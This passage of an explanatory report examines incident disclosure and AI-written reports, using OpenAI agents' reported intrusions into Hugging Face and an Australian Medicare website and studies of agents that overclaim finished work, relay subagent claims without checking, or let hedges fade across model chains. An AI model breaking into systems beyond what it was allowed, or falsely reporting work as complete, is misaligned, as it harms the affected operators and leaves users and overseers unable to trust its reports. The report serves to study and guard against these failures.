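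Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts the ten days from the intrusion to OpenAI's confirmation. The figure is roughly right, but the headline suggests that OpenAI knew all along. According to OpenAI's own account, which Willison took from a company talk in August, it told Hugging Face almost as soon as it knew, and the delay was mostly due to its failure to notice what its agents were doing. That may be a more serious failing than slow disclosure, but a rule requiring quick disclosure would not have fixed it. OpenAI has the most to gain from this account, and outsiders had little to check it against at first. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the investigation was still under way.

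### The Medicare email

OpenAI then searched its records for other incidents. It found that an agent researching spending on medicine had broken into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of this from an email. On 23 November 2026, the government released almost 100 pages of messages about the incident, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged into a timeline. All times are Australian:

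| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the website and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
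| 14 September | They start checking whether the flaw is real | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm it | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of it | 92 |

Some accounts give 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States. At least one news report dated the break-in to July, perhaps confusing it with the attack on Hugging Face. That error would make OpenAI look about a month quicker than it was.

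Nobody seems to have known about the break-in for most of the first 54 days, until OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of agent runs. The delay over the next 29 days is harder to excuse. OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But Services Australia still had to check the flaw for itself, and confirmed it four days after finding the email, with a weekend in between. The agency controlled the server, so it was better placed than OpenAI to find out what had happened there. If OpenAI had sent a tentative message in August, both could have investigated at the same time.

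The government caused the last nine days of the delay. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, although staff were supposed to check the inbox daily. Checking at the same time each day would have found it within 24 hours, so staff either missed a check or checked at irregular times. The report then moved up through the agency as staff confirmed each part of it.

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the way OpenAI gave notice was unacceptable. OpenAI had some reason to choose that inbox, because it existed for reports of security flaws and the people who read it knew how to fix them. A minister's office would have had to forward the email to them. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had already used the flaw, which made the matter more urgent than an ordinary tip-off. Services Australia's cybersecurity operations centre was staffed around the clock, so a phone call there,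 with the email as a written record, would have reached someone that night.

The wording may also have caused delay. OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", which means a weakness that could be exploited, although the email also said that its model had already read parts of the server's files and created a test file. On 14 September, the agency's head of cybersecurity told other executives about "a potential vulnerability". There is little sign of selective telling, since the email described what the model had done and offered supporting evidence and a briefing. But a busy reader who sorts messages by subject could easily have misclassified it.

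Once ministers knew about the breach, they had to decide what to tell the public, and the messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that at the first announcement, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's contact with three other government websites as "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public medical data from one of those organizations before it turned to Medicare. Marles was right that it had obtained only public information there, but "entirely normal" was a poor description of an attempt to get private data.

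### Telling early or checking first

Checking a report before passing it on can prevent false warnings, which waste the receiver's time and make the next warning less believable. The officials who recommended an evacuation near Three Mile Island acted on a number that a single phone call would have explained. But waiting for certainty may leave the receiver exposed for weeks.

A simple calculation shows how the balance depends on the time that checking takes. Suppose that a suspicion has a probability p of being correct. If it is wrong, telling the receiver immediately wastes an amount of their time, C. If it is right, each day of waiting costs them D, and checking takes T days. The average cost of telling them now is (1 − p) × C, and the average cost of waiting is p × D × T. Telling them now is therefore better when:

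p > C / (C + D × T)

Suppose a false notice wastes five days of staff time, and each day's delay in sending a true one does harm equal to one day of staff time. If checking takes one day, the sender should wait unless the suspicion is at least 83% likely to be right. If checking takes 29 days, as at OpenAI, the threshold falls to 15%. OpenAI had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, so its confidence was probably well above that threshold.

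The costs are hard to estimate, and C depends on who receives the notice. A false private message to the affected organization's security staff wastes a few days at worst. A false public announcement could cause panic or damage a company's reputation, so it makes sense to tell the affected organization first and the public later. The formula also assumes that only the sender can check, which makes waiting look better than it is when the receiver could help.

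An early notice can be limited to what the sender knows. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal data and some credentials, while it was still assessing the effect on customers and partners. It published a technical reconstruction on 27 July. Dubach argues that the first notice had the right level of certainty for the evidence at the time. The notice did not identify the attacker, but it was useful because it prompted OpenAI to get in touch.

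Early notices become misleading when nobody updates them. Cruise's first press statement matched what the people who wrote it apparently knew at 12:53 a.m., but it was misleading within hours. NHTSA's sequence of reports after 1, 10 and 30 days is meant to solve this problem, but Cruise's ten-day report shows how it can fail if the person writing the update can't find out what has changed. An early notice should state what the sender has confirmed, what they are still checking and when they will send an update. The receiver can then ask for the update if it doesn't arrive.

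### What changed afterwards

Cruise recalled 950 driverless systems and changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay still. It also replaced much of its senior leadership and created the post of chief safety officer. In a proposed settlement, it offered the CPUC $75,000 and more data about collisions and about cars pulling over after a fault. That data would help regulators more than the money, because they would rely less on what Cruise's staff chose to mention.

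Cruise had disbanded its 200-person online "war room" less than 24 hours after the accident, before anyone had compared what each regulator had been told. Quinn Emanuel recommended a smaller crisis team that would keep working until a crisis was over. It also recommended a small team, reporting to the chief executive, to handle all dealings with regulators. Such a team would make it clearer who is responsible, but it could also become a bottleneck or miss something that only a contractor at the scene knows, so it would need an easy way for anyone in the company to send it information.

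The Australian government set up a taskforce to investigate the Medicare incident and review how agencies handle cyber incidents involving AI. The minister responsible for Services Australia asked for the website's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected service. The incident has also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Such a law could set a deadline for companies to report incidents, but it would have to specify when the reporting period begins. If the period began when a company finished checking, OpenAI's 29 days might not count. Agencies also need to give companies a contact address that staff monitor around the clock.

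## When an AI system writes or relays the report

OpenAI learned of the Medicare break-in by searching the records of its agents' runs. Most people who use an AI agent never open such records. They read the short account the agent writes when it finishes, which can list work the agent did not do. AI systems also relay messages from other sources and can leave out the doubts those messages express. When they condense logs and alarms that are too long for anyone to read, the summary can hide the fact that part of the log was missing.

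### Reports that agents write about themselves

In an AI agent, a language model writes a command, and a surrounding program runs it and shows the model the result. This repeats until the model writes a final message to the user. The program usually logs each command and result. The model generates the final message a piece at a time, choosing each piece to fit the text so far, rather than copying the log. The log influences the wording, but the message can still contradict it.

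A gauge can be wrong too, but a physical mechanism connects the pressure in a tank to the number on the dial. TEPCO could therefore work backwards from Fukushima's strange water-level readings and find that water had boiled out of the gauges' pipes. No such mechanism connects an agent's sentence "I checked all twelve gauges" to the number of gauges it read. The agent may write the sentence only because reports of finished work often include one like it.

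The log records the commands the agent sent and the replies it received, which may not match the state of the world, as with the valve light at Three Mile Island. But it is still a much better record of the agent's actions than the agent's own account.

*MCAIR* (2026) defines the mismatch using two yes-or-no judgements, one on whether the log shows a completed task and one on whether the final report presents the task as complete. The report is unfaithful if the first answer is no and the second is yes. The definition leaves out intent, which is sensible because a false report misleads a responder just as badly whatever produced it.

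Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured a similar mismatch by asking 12 models to review folders of files and explain how they had scoped the review. The five tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for each model to take in all at once. Software counted a file as touched if the model's tools had returned even one line found only in that file. A separate model then compared each report with the list of touched files.

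| Outcome | Runs | Share of 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| It missed files and disclosed this | 152 | 13.3% |
| It missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

About 80% of the incomplete reviews were therefore misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The models also misled in different ways. Of Grok-4.6's 82 incomplete reviews, 54 left the gap unmentioned and only 8 claimed to be complete. When a review leaves the gap unmentioned, the reader has no false claim to check against the log.

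The researchers had planted defects in some of the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The false claims therefore hid missed defects as well as unopened files, although a good reviewer can sometimes find a problem without opening everything.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer service, where a database shows whether the agent did what the customer wanted. In one example, an agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of one. When agents failed, they still claimed success 45% of the time on airline tasks and 47% of the time on retail tasks. Most runs succeeded, so these false claims occurred in only about one in ten of all airline and retail runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim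 of success, about 12% of all success claims were false.

The 12% figure is more useful to someone who has just read "all done", because they don't know whether the task failed. It applies only to those tasks and models, and would be higher on harder tasks, where more runs fail.

Users of AI agents have complained about the same problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of their accounts, found 679 (10.3%) in which an agent had misreported its actions. In one, an agent left one of 15 files unchanged but reported that it had changed them all. In another 213 accounts (3.2%), the agent wrongly described the computer system it was working in. People seldom post about accurate reports, so these shares of complaints don't show how common the problem is in agents' work overall.

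The laboratories that build the models acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models, which include a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour found in coding work.

### True steps, false conclusions

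An AI system's report can overstate real work as well as invent actions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classed 235 of the unfaithful claims it examined (69.3%) as overstating what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to a different place from the one the user's request was tracking. Another agent reported that a program "should start normally", although its test had not run the program's actual services. That agent added certainty, as the supervisor did by calling Tank 4 "stable".

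Numbers can be wrong in two ways that need different checks. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers written by AI research agents, separates *fabrication*, where nothing produced the number, from *misattribution*, where the number is real but belongs to another experiment, measurement or run. Searching the log for the number exposes a fabrication but makes a misattribution look more convincing, because the number is there. The helicopter reading from Three Mile Island misled NRC headquarters because it was misattributed.

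An agent may also pass on a claim from another agent. Many systems let a main agent hand parts of a job to *subagents* and combine their results. In its card for Opus 5, as quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The user then reads a summary of a summary, and uncertainty absorption happens inside what looks like a single machine. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, telling them to use subagents in half the runs and forbidding it in the other half. Subagents helped the agents cover more files, but a large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

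The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is also generated text, and not necessarily an accurate record of how they reached a decision. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models' explanations left out what had driven their answers. In Advani's customer-service data, a model that reasons at length had the highest rate of false success, at 79% of its failures. Its written reasoning contained arguments that the task was complete instead of checks. An investigator can use such reasoning as a clue about where to look, but should not use it to settle what happened.

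The right fix for a false report depends on its cause. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that move around and handle objects, and some reported success without making any progress. The study could not establish whether they had misjudged the situation or were using the report as a default way to end the task. Better sensors would help with the first cause. For the second, designers could give the agent another way to stop, such as a "could not finish" option that is as easy to choose as "done".

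Some of those agents made the opposite error. One model reached its goal in 399 separate attempts but did not report success in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. A responder who hears nothing from such an agent cannot conclude that the job is unfinished.

### Messages passed from model to model

After an agent writes a report, another model may shorten it for a supervisor, and a third may turn it into an alert. Researchers have tested such chains with the method Bartlett used on people.

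In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had a model translate short documents from English into another language and back, 100 times each. They used 150 documents from each of three collections (news, book summaries and film scripts). Another model then split the resulting text into single facts and checked each against the original.

The figure 50,000 stayed in one news story through repeated translation, but its currency, recipient and meaning changed. In the original, a lorry driver received a fine after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a £50,000 car. In the version after ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 100 rounds, a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that had caused an explosion.

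The amount of distortion depended on three things:

- **Language.** Texts lost facts slowest through French and fastest through Thai. With news articles, the average rate of loss was about four and a half times as high for Thai as for French with the model Llama, and more than five times as high with Mistral.
- **Model.** Mistral lost facts faster than Llama. Using both in one chain made French slightly worse than either alone, but for Thai the mixture fell between the two.
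- **Length and complexity.** In the hardest test, each round passed through four other languages. After ten rounds, only about 5% of the facts in the text still matched the original. Each round involved five translations, so this was 50 relays.

Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, reduced the loss of facts. At nearly zero, the texts lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. Stricter instructions to preserve the content also helped. The models were small even for 2025, with seven to nine billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the rates probably overstate what a leading model would do now. Emergency messages are also rarely translated through Thai 100 times.

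Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used only English and a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each copy of the model received a text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. In the first test, a 195-word news article about library repairs went through 100 passes, and the researchers repeated the chain 100 times. An average of 8.8 of the 26 pieces of information they tracked survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words.

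The *half-life* in this table is the number of passes before half of the information of that type had gone:

| Type of information | Left after 100 passes | Half-life in passes |
|---|---|---|
| Place name | 100% | Over 100 |
| Organization name | 50% | Over 100 |
| Dates | 35% | Between 7 and 57 |
| Vote count | 30% | Between 7 and 57 |
| Percentages, quotations and durations | Under 25% | 1 to 3 |
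| Claims and hedges | Under 25% | 1 |

The last row matters most for a short chain. A half-life of one pass means a single relay removed about half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase". If hedges kept disappearing at that rate, only one in eight would survive three relays. The evidence is thin, though, because the article contained only two hedges. The instruction to share "the important parts" also encouraged the model to cut. Asking the last model to write for a human reader restored almost nothing, as expected, because that model had no other source.

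A second test used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a certainty scale from 0 to 10, and after 100 passes all of them were near 4.4. Uncertainty absorption among people only makes a report sound more certain, but these chains also made firm texts more tentative, so they could weaken a warning that should be firm.

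Strong emotion also faded. On a seven-point scale of emotional intensity, an excited post about a new job fell from 6.75 to 3.65, and a slightly calmer one fell from 5.05 to 1.50, below a post that had started out milder than either. A job announcement is very different from an emergency call, but if a frightened caller's words went through the same process, the dispatcher could lose an early sign that the call was serious. In a text that set out three points of view on data privacy, fewer than one survived on average. Such a loss would be a problem for someone like Gerusky, whose dissent at Three Mile Island was correct.

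Ghafouri and Ferrara then gave people either an original text or one that had gone through 100 passes. The passed-on texts had lost much of the detail that a reader could use to judge them, yet readers found them more credible and better written. Readers also remembered fewer of the facts from these texts and got a less balanced picture.

### Telling a model to be accurate

How well a chain preserves a message depends partly on the instructions its members receive. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of experiments that use AI models to simulate human society, repeated a 2025 telephone game in which 15 agents were told to pass a message on "as accurately as possible". In the replication, one group received that instruction, a second did not, and a third group was told to be as inaccurate as possible. The replication measured how close each message stayed to the original in meaning.

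Without the instruction, the messages drifted faster, and the difference was statistically clear. The critique concludes that the high accuracy in the original experiment came from the instruction rather than from the agents' spontaneous behaviour. This is a problem for anyone using the models to study how rumours spread among people, but it is useful to engineers, who can easily add a sentence to the instructions. It also agrees with Mohamed and colleagues' findings on stricter instructions.

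The critique also reports no statistical difference between agents with no instruction and agents told to be inaccurate, but this does not show that the two groups performed equally. The estimated gap between them (0.044) was four times the gap between the first two groups (0.011), but it was much less precise and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.079).

Similarity in meaning is also a crude measure of accuracy in an emergency. Software calculates it by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. "The relief valve on Tank 4 is open" and "The relief valve on Tank 4 is closed" can get a high similarity score because they share a topic and nearly all their words, but they call for opposite responses.

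None of these experiments resembles the chain an emergency director is likely to face. That chain might have one to three AI relays, carry a few readings instead of a news story, and end with someone who can ask a question. A result after 100 passes shows where texts drift if nobody intervenes, but it is weak evidence of how much one careful relay loses. The early passes are more relevant, and they lost doubts and percentages that a decision-maker needs.

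In all the experiments, each model saw only the previous model's text. Designers can also avoid this limitation by using ordinary software to copy a reading's value, unit, place and time from the machine to every recipient, without passing them through a language model. The model can add an explanation underneath. The copied reading then serves the same purpose as the printed sheet in the nurses' handovers. This works for readings that fit into fixed fields, but a witness's description of smoke still has to be relayed as ordinary text, so the original should be sent along with each relayed version.

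### Summaries of logs too long to read

The strongest reason to accept these risks is that a computer network can produce far more entries than an alarm flood in a control room. Hugging Face faced this problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how language models helped to detect the attack by sorting security signals from everyday noise. Afterwards, the company ran AI agents over more than 17,000 logged events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the passwords and keys that the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

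The estimate is plausible. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline from the company, with about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. Someone who spent 30 seconds on each action would need nearly 150 hours to read them all. A team could divide the work, but its members would then have to piece together what each had seen, and the attacker might still have had working passwords while they did so.

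The team first tried to run the analysis with leading models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), at least one of these models came from a leading US company. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Filters that block attack commands are generally reasonable, but responders need to find out before an emergency whether the filters will block them too. A control room that depends on an outside provider would also lose access to the model if the incident cut its internet connection.

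The published accounts of the analysis also show how a summary can leave out a gap. The first notice, on 16 July, describes the events as the "full attacker action log". The later timeline covers only the actions the company could recover from some of the agent's logs, and says the models deciphered "most" of the encrypted commands. "Full" may have fairly described everything the company held at the time, but a reader could easily take it to mean that nothing was missing.

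Missing entries matter because responders use summaries to decide what is safe. The first notice reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. How reassuring this is depends on how much of the attacker's activity the evidence covered. If a summary leaves that out, responders can't tell from it whether the search was thorough or partial.

A model can also add an explanation that the log does not contain. Suppose a plant's log shows that a pump stopped at 02:10 and a low-flow alarm sounded at 02:11. A summary that reads "pump failure caused low flow" states a cause, when the log records only the order of events. The summary is probably right, but it leaves out the possibility of a burst pipe, and an operator who sees only one explanation has less reason to send someone to look. Alarm suppression carries a similar risk, but engineers can review suppression rules in advance,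 which they cannot do with a model's summary.

Longer material may make inaccurate reports more likely. *K-Bench* (2026) tested agents on real requests from scientists, and AI judges flagged overclaiming in 33.9% of assessments when the task came with attached files and in 25.4% when it did not. Tasks with attachments may also be harder in other ways. Smyth and colleagues' file reviews are perhaps closer to reading logs. Agents missed files in two-thirds of those runs, even though everything fitted within their limits.

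### Checking an AI system's report

The most useful fix is to link every important statement to the raw entries behind it. A summary might read "The attacker copied two access keys (entries 4,112 and 4,118)". Software can check that those entries exist and contain the keys, and a responder can open them in seconds. A link exposes an invented action immediately, but it exposes a misattributed number only if the responder also checks where the entry came from, so each entry should show its machine, place and time.

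The link has to lead to the original record, because the text that an agent reads may already be wrong. A tool's result usually passes through a *formatter*, code that turns it into text for the model. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) warns that a formatter can omit or misstate what the code recorded, such as how much it searched or whether it cut a list short. Suppose a search finds 4,000 suspicious entries but the formatter passes on only the first 100, under the heading "Results: 100". The agent will report 100 entries, and a second model that checks the report against the same text will agree. Engineers can fix this by changing the heading to "Showing 100 of 4,000". The study proposes having an AI system go through every formatter in a codebase and compare its text with what the code did, ideally using real logs.

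Summaries should state their gaps in the same way, and software should do the counting. Asking the agent is not enough, since Smyth and colleagues' agents were told to explain the scope of their reviews and most still misdescribed incomplete ones. The program that runs the agent can count the entries that reach the model, and could print a line above the summary such as "Read 9,400 of 17,600 entries; could not decipher 1,200". This count is hard to fake and takes almost no time to produce, but it shows only that the text reached the model, and the agent may still have ignored some of it.

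People can check a sample of the summary. If a model had misdescribed 5% of the 6,280 clusters in the Hugging Face log, a responder who checked 60 of them at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Checking ten would give a 40% chance. At five minutes a cluster, checking 60 takes five hours, which is reasonable for an investigation but too slow for most urgent decisions.

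Random sampling is also unlikely to find a single serious mistake. If the model got only one cluster wrong, the one in which the attacker created a hidden account, checking 60 random clusters would find the mistake about 1% of the time. Responders should check every entry that an urgent decision depends on, and use random samples to judge how far to trust the rest.

### A second reader

Another option is to have a second model read the same material, but models disagree about what counts as a false claim. *K-Bench* had three AI judges assess each of 1,602 runs:

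| Judges who flagged overclaiming | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| At least one | 54.4% |
| At least two | 26.9% |
| All three | 12.9% |

A team would look at more than half of the runs if it investigated every flag, and about one in eight if it waited for all three judges to agree. These figures don't establish which judge was right, so they can't be used to work out how many real errors each rule would catch.

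Advani asked five models to judge transcripts of customer-service runs and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones. He could check their answers because the database recorded whether each task had succeeded. When picking the false success from a pair containing one of each, a judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No model scored above 0.65, even with a full description of what the task required, while a much simpler program that counted words and phrases scored 0.83. The models tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had finished.

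The simple program had an advantage because Advani had trained it on examples from the same kind of work. It would need new examples for a control room, and it might fail if a new model phrased its reports differently. Several of the judges are well behind the current models. But the result is a good reason not to assume a second model will catch the first one's errors, particularly if it reads the first one's conclusion before the evidence.

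A second reader is more useful if they can check the result themselves. In Advani's telecom tasks, a simulated customer could check whether the repair had worked, and agents falsely claimed success in 3% of failures, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. The telecom tasks may have differed in other ways, and Advani wants more tests of this kind before attributing the difference to the customer's check. That explanation is plausible, though, because a customer whose phone still has no signal won't be persuaded by a message saying the repair worked.

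An outside investigator needs access to the original records. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, on an outside assessment of the models' behavior. Outsiders have less reason to accept a flattering explanation, but if they see only the logs that a company selects, they miss whatever those logs leave out. Hugging Face had a stronger check for part of its reconstruction. It compared the attacking agent's logs with its own server records, so a command that appeared in both had been recorded on two separate systems.

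## Direct data links and shared listening

Investigators can take days to compare one system's records with another's, but someone deciding on an evacuation needs the machine's readings within minutes. A *direct data link* sends the readings to remote decision-makers without a person relaying them. This prevents misheard numbers and forgotten units, but it removes the person who might have mentioned that a gauge was broken. NASA's mission control kept people relaying reports and let many others listen in.

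### The Emergency Response Data System

At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, got its information about plant conditions by telephone. It now runs the Emergency Response Data System (ERDS), which carries readings from nuclear plants' computers to its own. The NRC's *Emergency Response Data System (Generic Letter 89-15)* (1989), a letter asking plant owners to join, says that sending routine data and checking doubtful values by telephone took too long, that there were too many errors, and that updates came irregularly. The current guidance, the NRC's *Emergency Response Data System* (2022), adds that errors "create false issues" that distract experts from the real problems.

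The list for a pressurized-water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, has 30 entries. A caller who took half a minute to give each one in the six-part form would need 15 minutes for the whole list. In that time, a pressure rising as fast as the one in Tank 4 would rise by 1.2 bar. ERDS sends the whole list every 15 seconds, in which the pressure would rise by only 0.02 bar.

The readings fall into four groups:

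| Group | Examples | What the NRC uses them to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor core and cooling system | Pressure, coolant temperatures, pressurizer level | Whether the fuel is damaged or soon will be |
| Containment building | Pressure, hydrogen, water in the sump | Whether the building could fail |
| Radioactive releases | Monitors on escaping gas and liquid | How soon the public could be in danger, and how badly |
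| Weather | Wind speed and direction, stability of the air | Where a release would travel |

The NRC chose these groups to suit its main job in an emergency, which is to make sure the plant recommends the right protective measures to outside authorities. The list does not cover everything that mattered in 1979. With this feed, remote staff would have seen the odd combination of low pressure and a high pressurizer level, but not the position of the relief valve. The helicopter reading of 1,200 millirems per hour would still have come by phone, because the feed carries only data from the plant's computer.

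The NRC cannot switch the feed on remotely. The plant must do so as soon as possible after declaring an "alert" or any more serious emergency, and within an hour at most. If the owners of Tank 4 had declared an emergency when the cooling failed at 13:30, the same rule would have let them wait until 14:30, ten minutes after the valve opened. The plant also doesn't have to send readings from before it switched the feed on, so the first screen can show a pressure without showing that it has been rising. The NRC encourages plants to leave the feed on all the time so they don't have to start it in an emergency.

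The data goes to the NRC's operations center in Maryland and its regional response centers. State agencies near the plant can also see it under an agreement with the NRC. One purpose of sharing the feed is to keep the state and the NRC from working with different figures. But if a gauge is wrong, both will see the same wrong figure, much as NORAD and the Pentagon saw the same false attack.

The NRC kept the telephone line because instruments do not record what the plant's staff intend to do next or what protective measures they recommend. The line also carries readings that are missing from the plant's computer. NRC staff can type these into the ERDS database, so a misheard number can still be stored alongside the automatic readings.

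### What arrives with each reading

An ERDS message includes the time and, for each instrument, a code, a value and a quality tag such as "good", "suspect" or "bad". It ends with a *checksum*, a number that the receiving computer can recalculate to detect a damaged message. Plants that can send exercise data may send it to a separate server, a precaution NORAD lacked in November 1979.

The NRC also keeps a library that explains what each reading means at each plant. One sample entry describes a water tank whose level appears as a percentage. At 0%, the tank still holds 245,000 gallons (about 930,000 litres), because the scale covers only the part the plant normally uses. Someone who heard "the tank is at zero" over the phone would probably think it was empty. Another entry describes a flow meter that reads low when it fails, so a reading of zero could mean that no water is flowing or that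 the meter has broken. A viewer who knows this can check whether the water level downstream is falling.

This solves much of the problem of lost context, as long as the library is correct. Plants have up to 30 days after a change to send the NRC a new entry. If a plant changed the tank's scale the day before an accident, the NRC could still be using the old scale. A wrong library entry will mislead every viewer until someone corrects it, whereas a person may give the wrong unit only once.

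Combining readings from several sensors can also hide a fault. The tank level in the sample entry is the average of two sensor readings. If one sensor sticks at 80% while the other correctly falls to 20%, the average is 50%, which looks reasonable. The plant's software might tag the value as suspect, but an operator who can see both readings has a better chance of finding the fault. The NRC generally prefers combined readings but asks for separate ones from each cooling loop, because an accident may affect only one loop.

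### Evidence that ERDS works

The NRC tested the idea before 1989 with the owners of three nuclear plants, McGuire, LaSalle and Zion. It reported that its response teams worked more efficiently, assessed the situation sooner and were better at predicting what would happen next. The teams asked the plants fewer questions about individual readings and more about the overall situation and planned repairs, which reduced talking on the phone.

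These results are plausible, but they come from an agency that was trying to persuade plant owners to join, and the letter gives no error rates or times. It predicts "excellent" accuracy because no people handle the data, which is a good reason to expect fewer copying errors but does not show that the teams made better decisions. A stronger test would give the same simulated accident to teams with the feed and teams with only a telephone, then compare their evacuation advice and how long they took to give it.

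Emergency activations are rare. The NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Emergency Response Data System*, a paperwork estimate from about 2013, allows for seven a year and 416 tests by plants. The tests check that the connection works, but not whether NRC staff would understand an unfamiliar accident. The feed takes work away from the people dealing with the accident, but somebody still has to interpret the data. The estimate allows 100 hours of NRC staff time to review the data from each activation, compared with four hours of work at the plant.

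### Voice loops in mission control

Controllers in Houston had continuous data from the space shuttle on their screens, but they also depended on hearing one another. A *voice loop* is an audio channel that connects people in different places, and anyone who selects it can listen. *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, 1999) describes how controllers used the loops, based on interviews and more than 130 hours of observation during parts of four missions and 27 simulations.

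About 16 controllers worked in the "front room", each responsible for one part of the shuttle or the mission, such as the electrical system. Specialists in back rooms supported them. A controller could talk on only one loop at a time but usually listened to at least four:

- the flight director's loop, for brief reports to the person in charge
- the air-to-ground loop, on which one controller spoke to the astronauts
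- a support loop, on which the controller and the back-room specialists discussed details
- a conference loop, which stayed quiet until controllers of connected systems needed to talk

Controllers adjusted the volume of each loop and switched loops on and off as events changed. They kept other loops in the background while they worked, and listened more closely when something did not match what they expected.

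In one simulation, the controller for the shuttle's mechanical systems saw her data change abruptly. She listened to the astronauts for signs of trouble and to the flight director's loop to learn whether other controllers had seen anything strange. Meanwhile, she discussed the data with her specialists and warned a colleague on a conference loop. She then heard the electrical controller tell the flight director that part of the power supply had failed, which explained her readings. The electrical controller did not have to know she needed this information.

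### Catching errors by overhearing

The loops also protected messages that passed through several people. When a controller wanted the astronauts to open a valve, the request went to the flight director, then to the controller who spoke to the crew, then to the crew. Anyone listening, including the controller who had made the request, could interrupt if it changed along the way. The flight director and the controller who spoke to the crew sat side by side but mostly talked over the loop so that others could hear. The astronauts read their instructions back, and many more people checked the reply than in ordinary read-back.

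Patterson and colleagues argue that shared listening made relays less prone to error than private conversations. They did not count the errors that listeners caught or compare the loops with private lines, so the size of the benefit is unknown. If each of five listeners had a 20% chance of noticing a mistake, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would notice would be about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). But listeners are not independent if they all rely on the speaker, as some may have done on the Vincennes. A loop works best when listeners have their own instruments and feel free to interrupt.

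Loops can also reduce uncertainty absorption, because people who hear a conclusion can listen to the discussion behind it. During the launch of the shuttle mission STS-76, a specialist noticed that the amount of hydraulic fluid was falling. The specialist and the front-room controller estimated the leak rate separately, then compared answers and settled on 0.3% to 0.6% a minute. That was below the 1% a minute at which they would have abandoned the ascent. The controller reported the leak briefly to the flight director, and many other controllers switched to the support loop to hear the details. When the controller later suggested shortening the mission from seven days to three, these controllers had already had time to consider how that would affect their own systems.

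Listening in also prevents unnecessary calls. A controller could listen to a colleague's support loop to judge how busy the colleague was before interrupting, and the flight director could follow a diagnosis without asking for an update. In an emergency at a chemical plant, ten people who wanted to know the pressure in a tank could listen to one commentary instead of each calling the operator.

Each loop gives people more to listen to, though, so controllers used the flight director's loop only for important matters. STS-76 used 164 loops, which NASA had arranged in advance to match mission control's organization. Agencies that meet for the first time in a disaster would not know which channel to choose or what the specialists' shorthand meant. People also miss what happens while they are away. Patterson and Woods, in *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle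 Mission Control*, observed 16 handovers during the same mission and found that missing updates could leave controllers unprepared.

### Readings without the operator's knowledge

Patterson and colleagues considered letting every controller see every other controller's screen and concluded that this would deprive controllers of their colleagues' interpretation. A low fluid reading could mean a leak or could be an effect of temperature, and the specialists on that system can best tell which. An electrical controller with the same numbers would have to repeat their work, probably less well.

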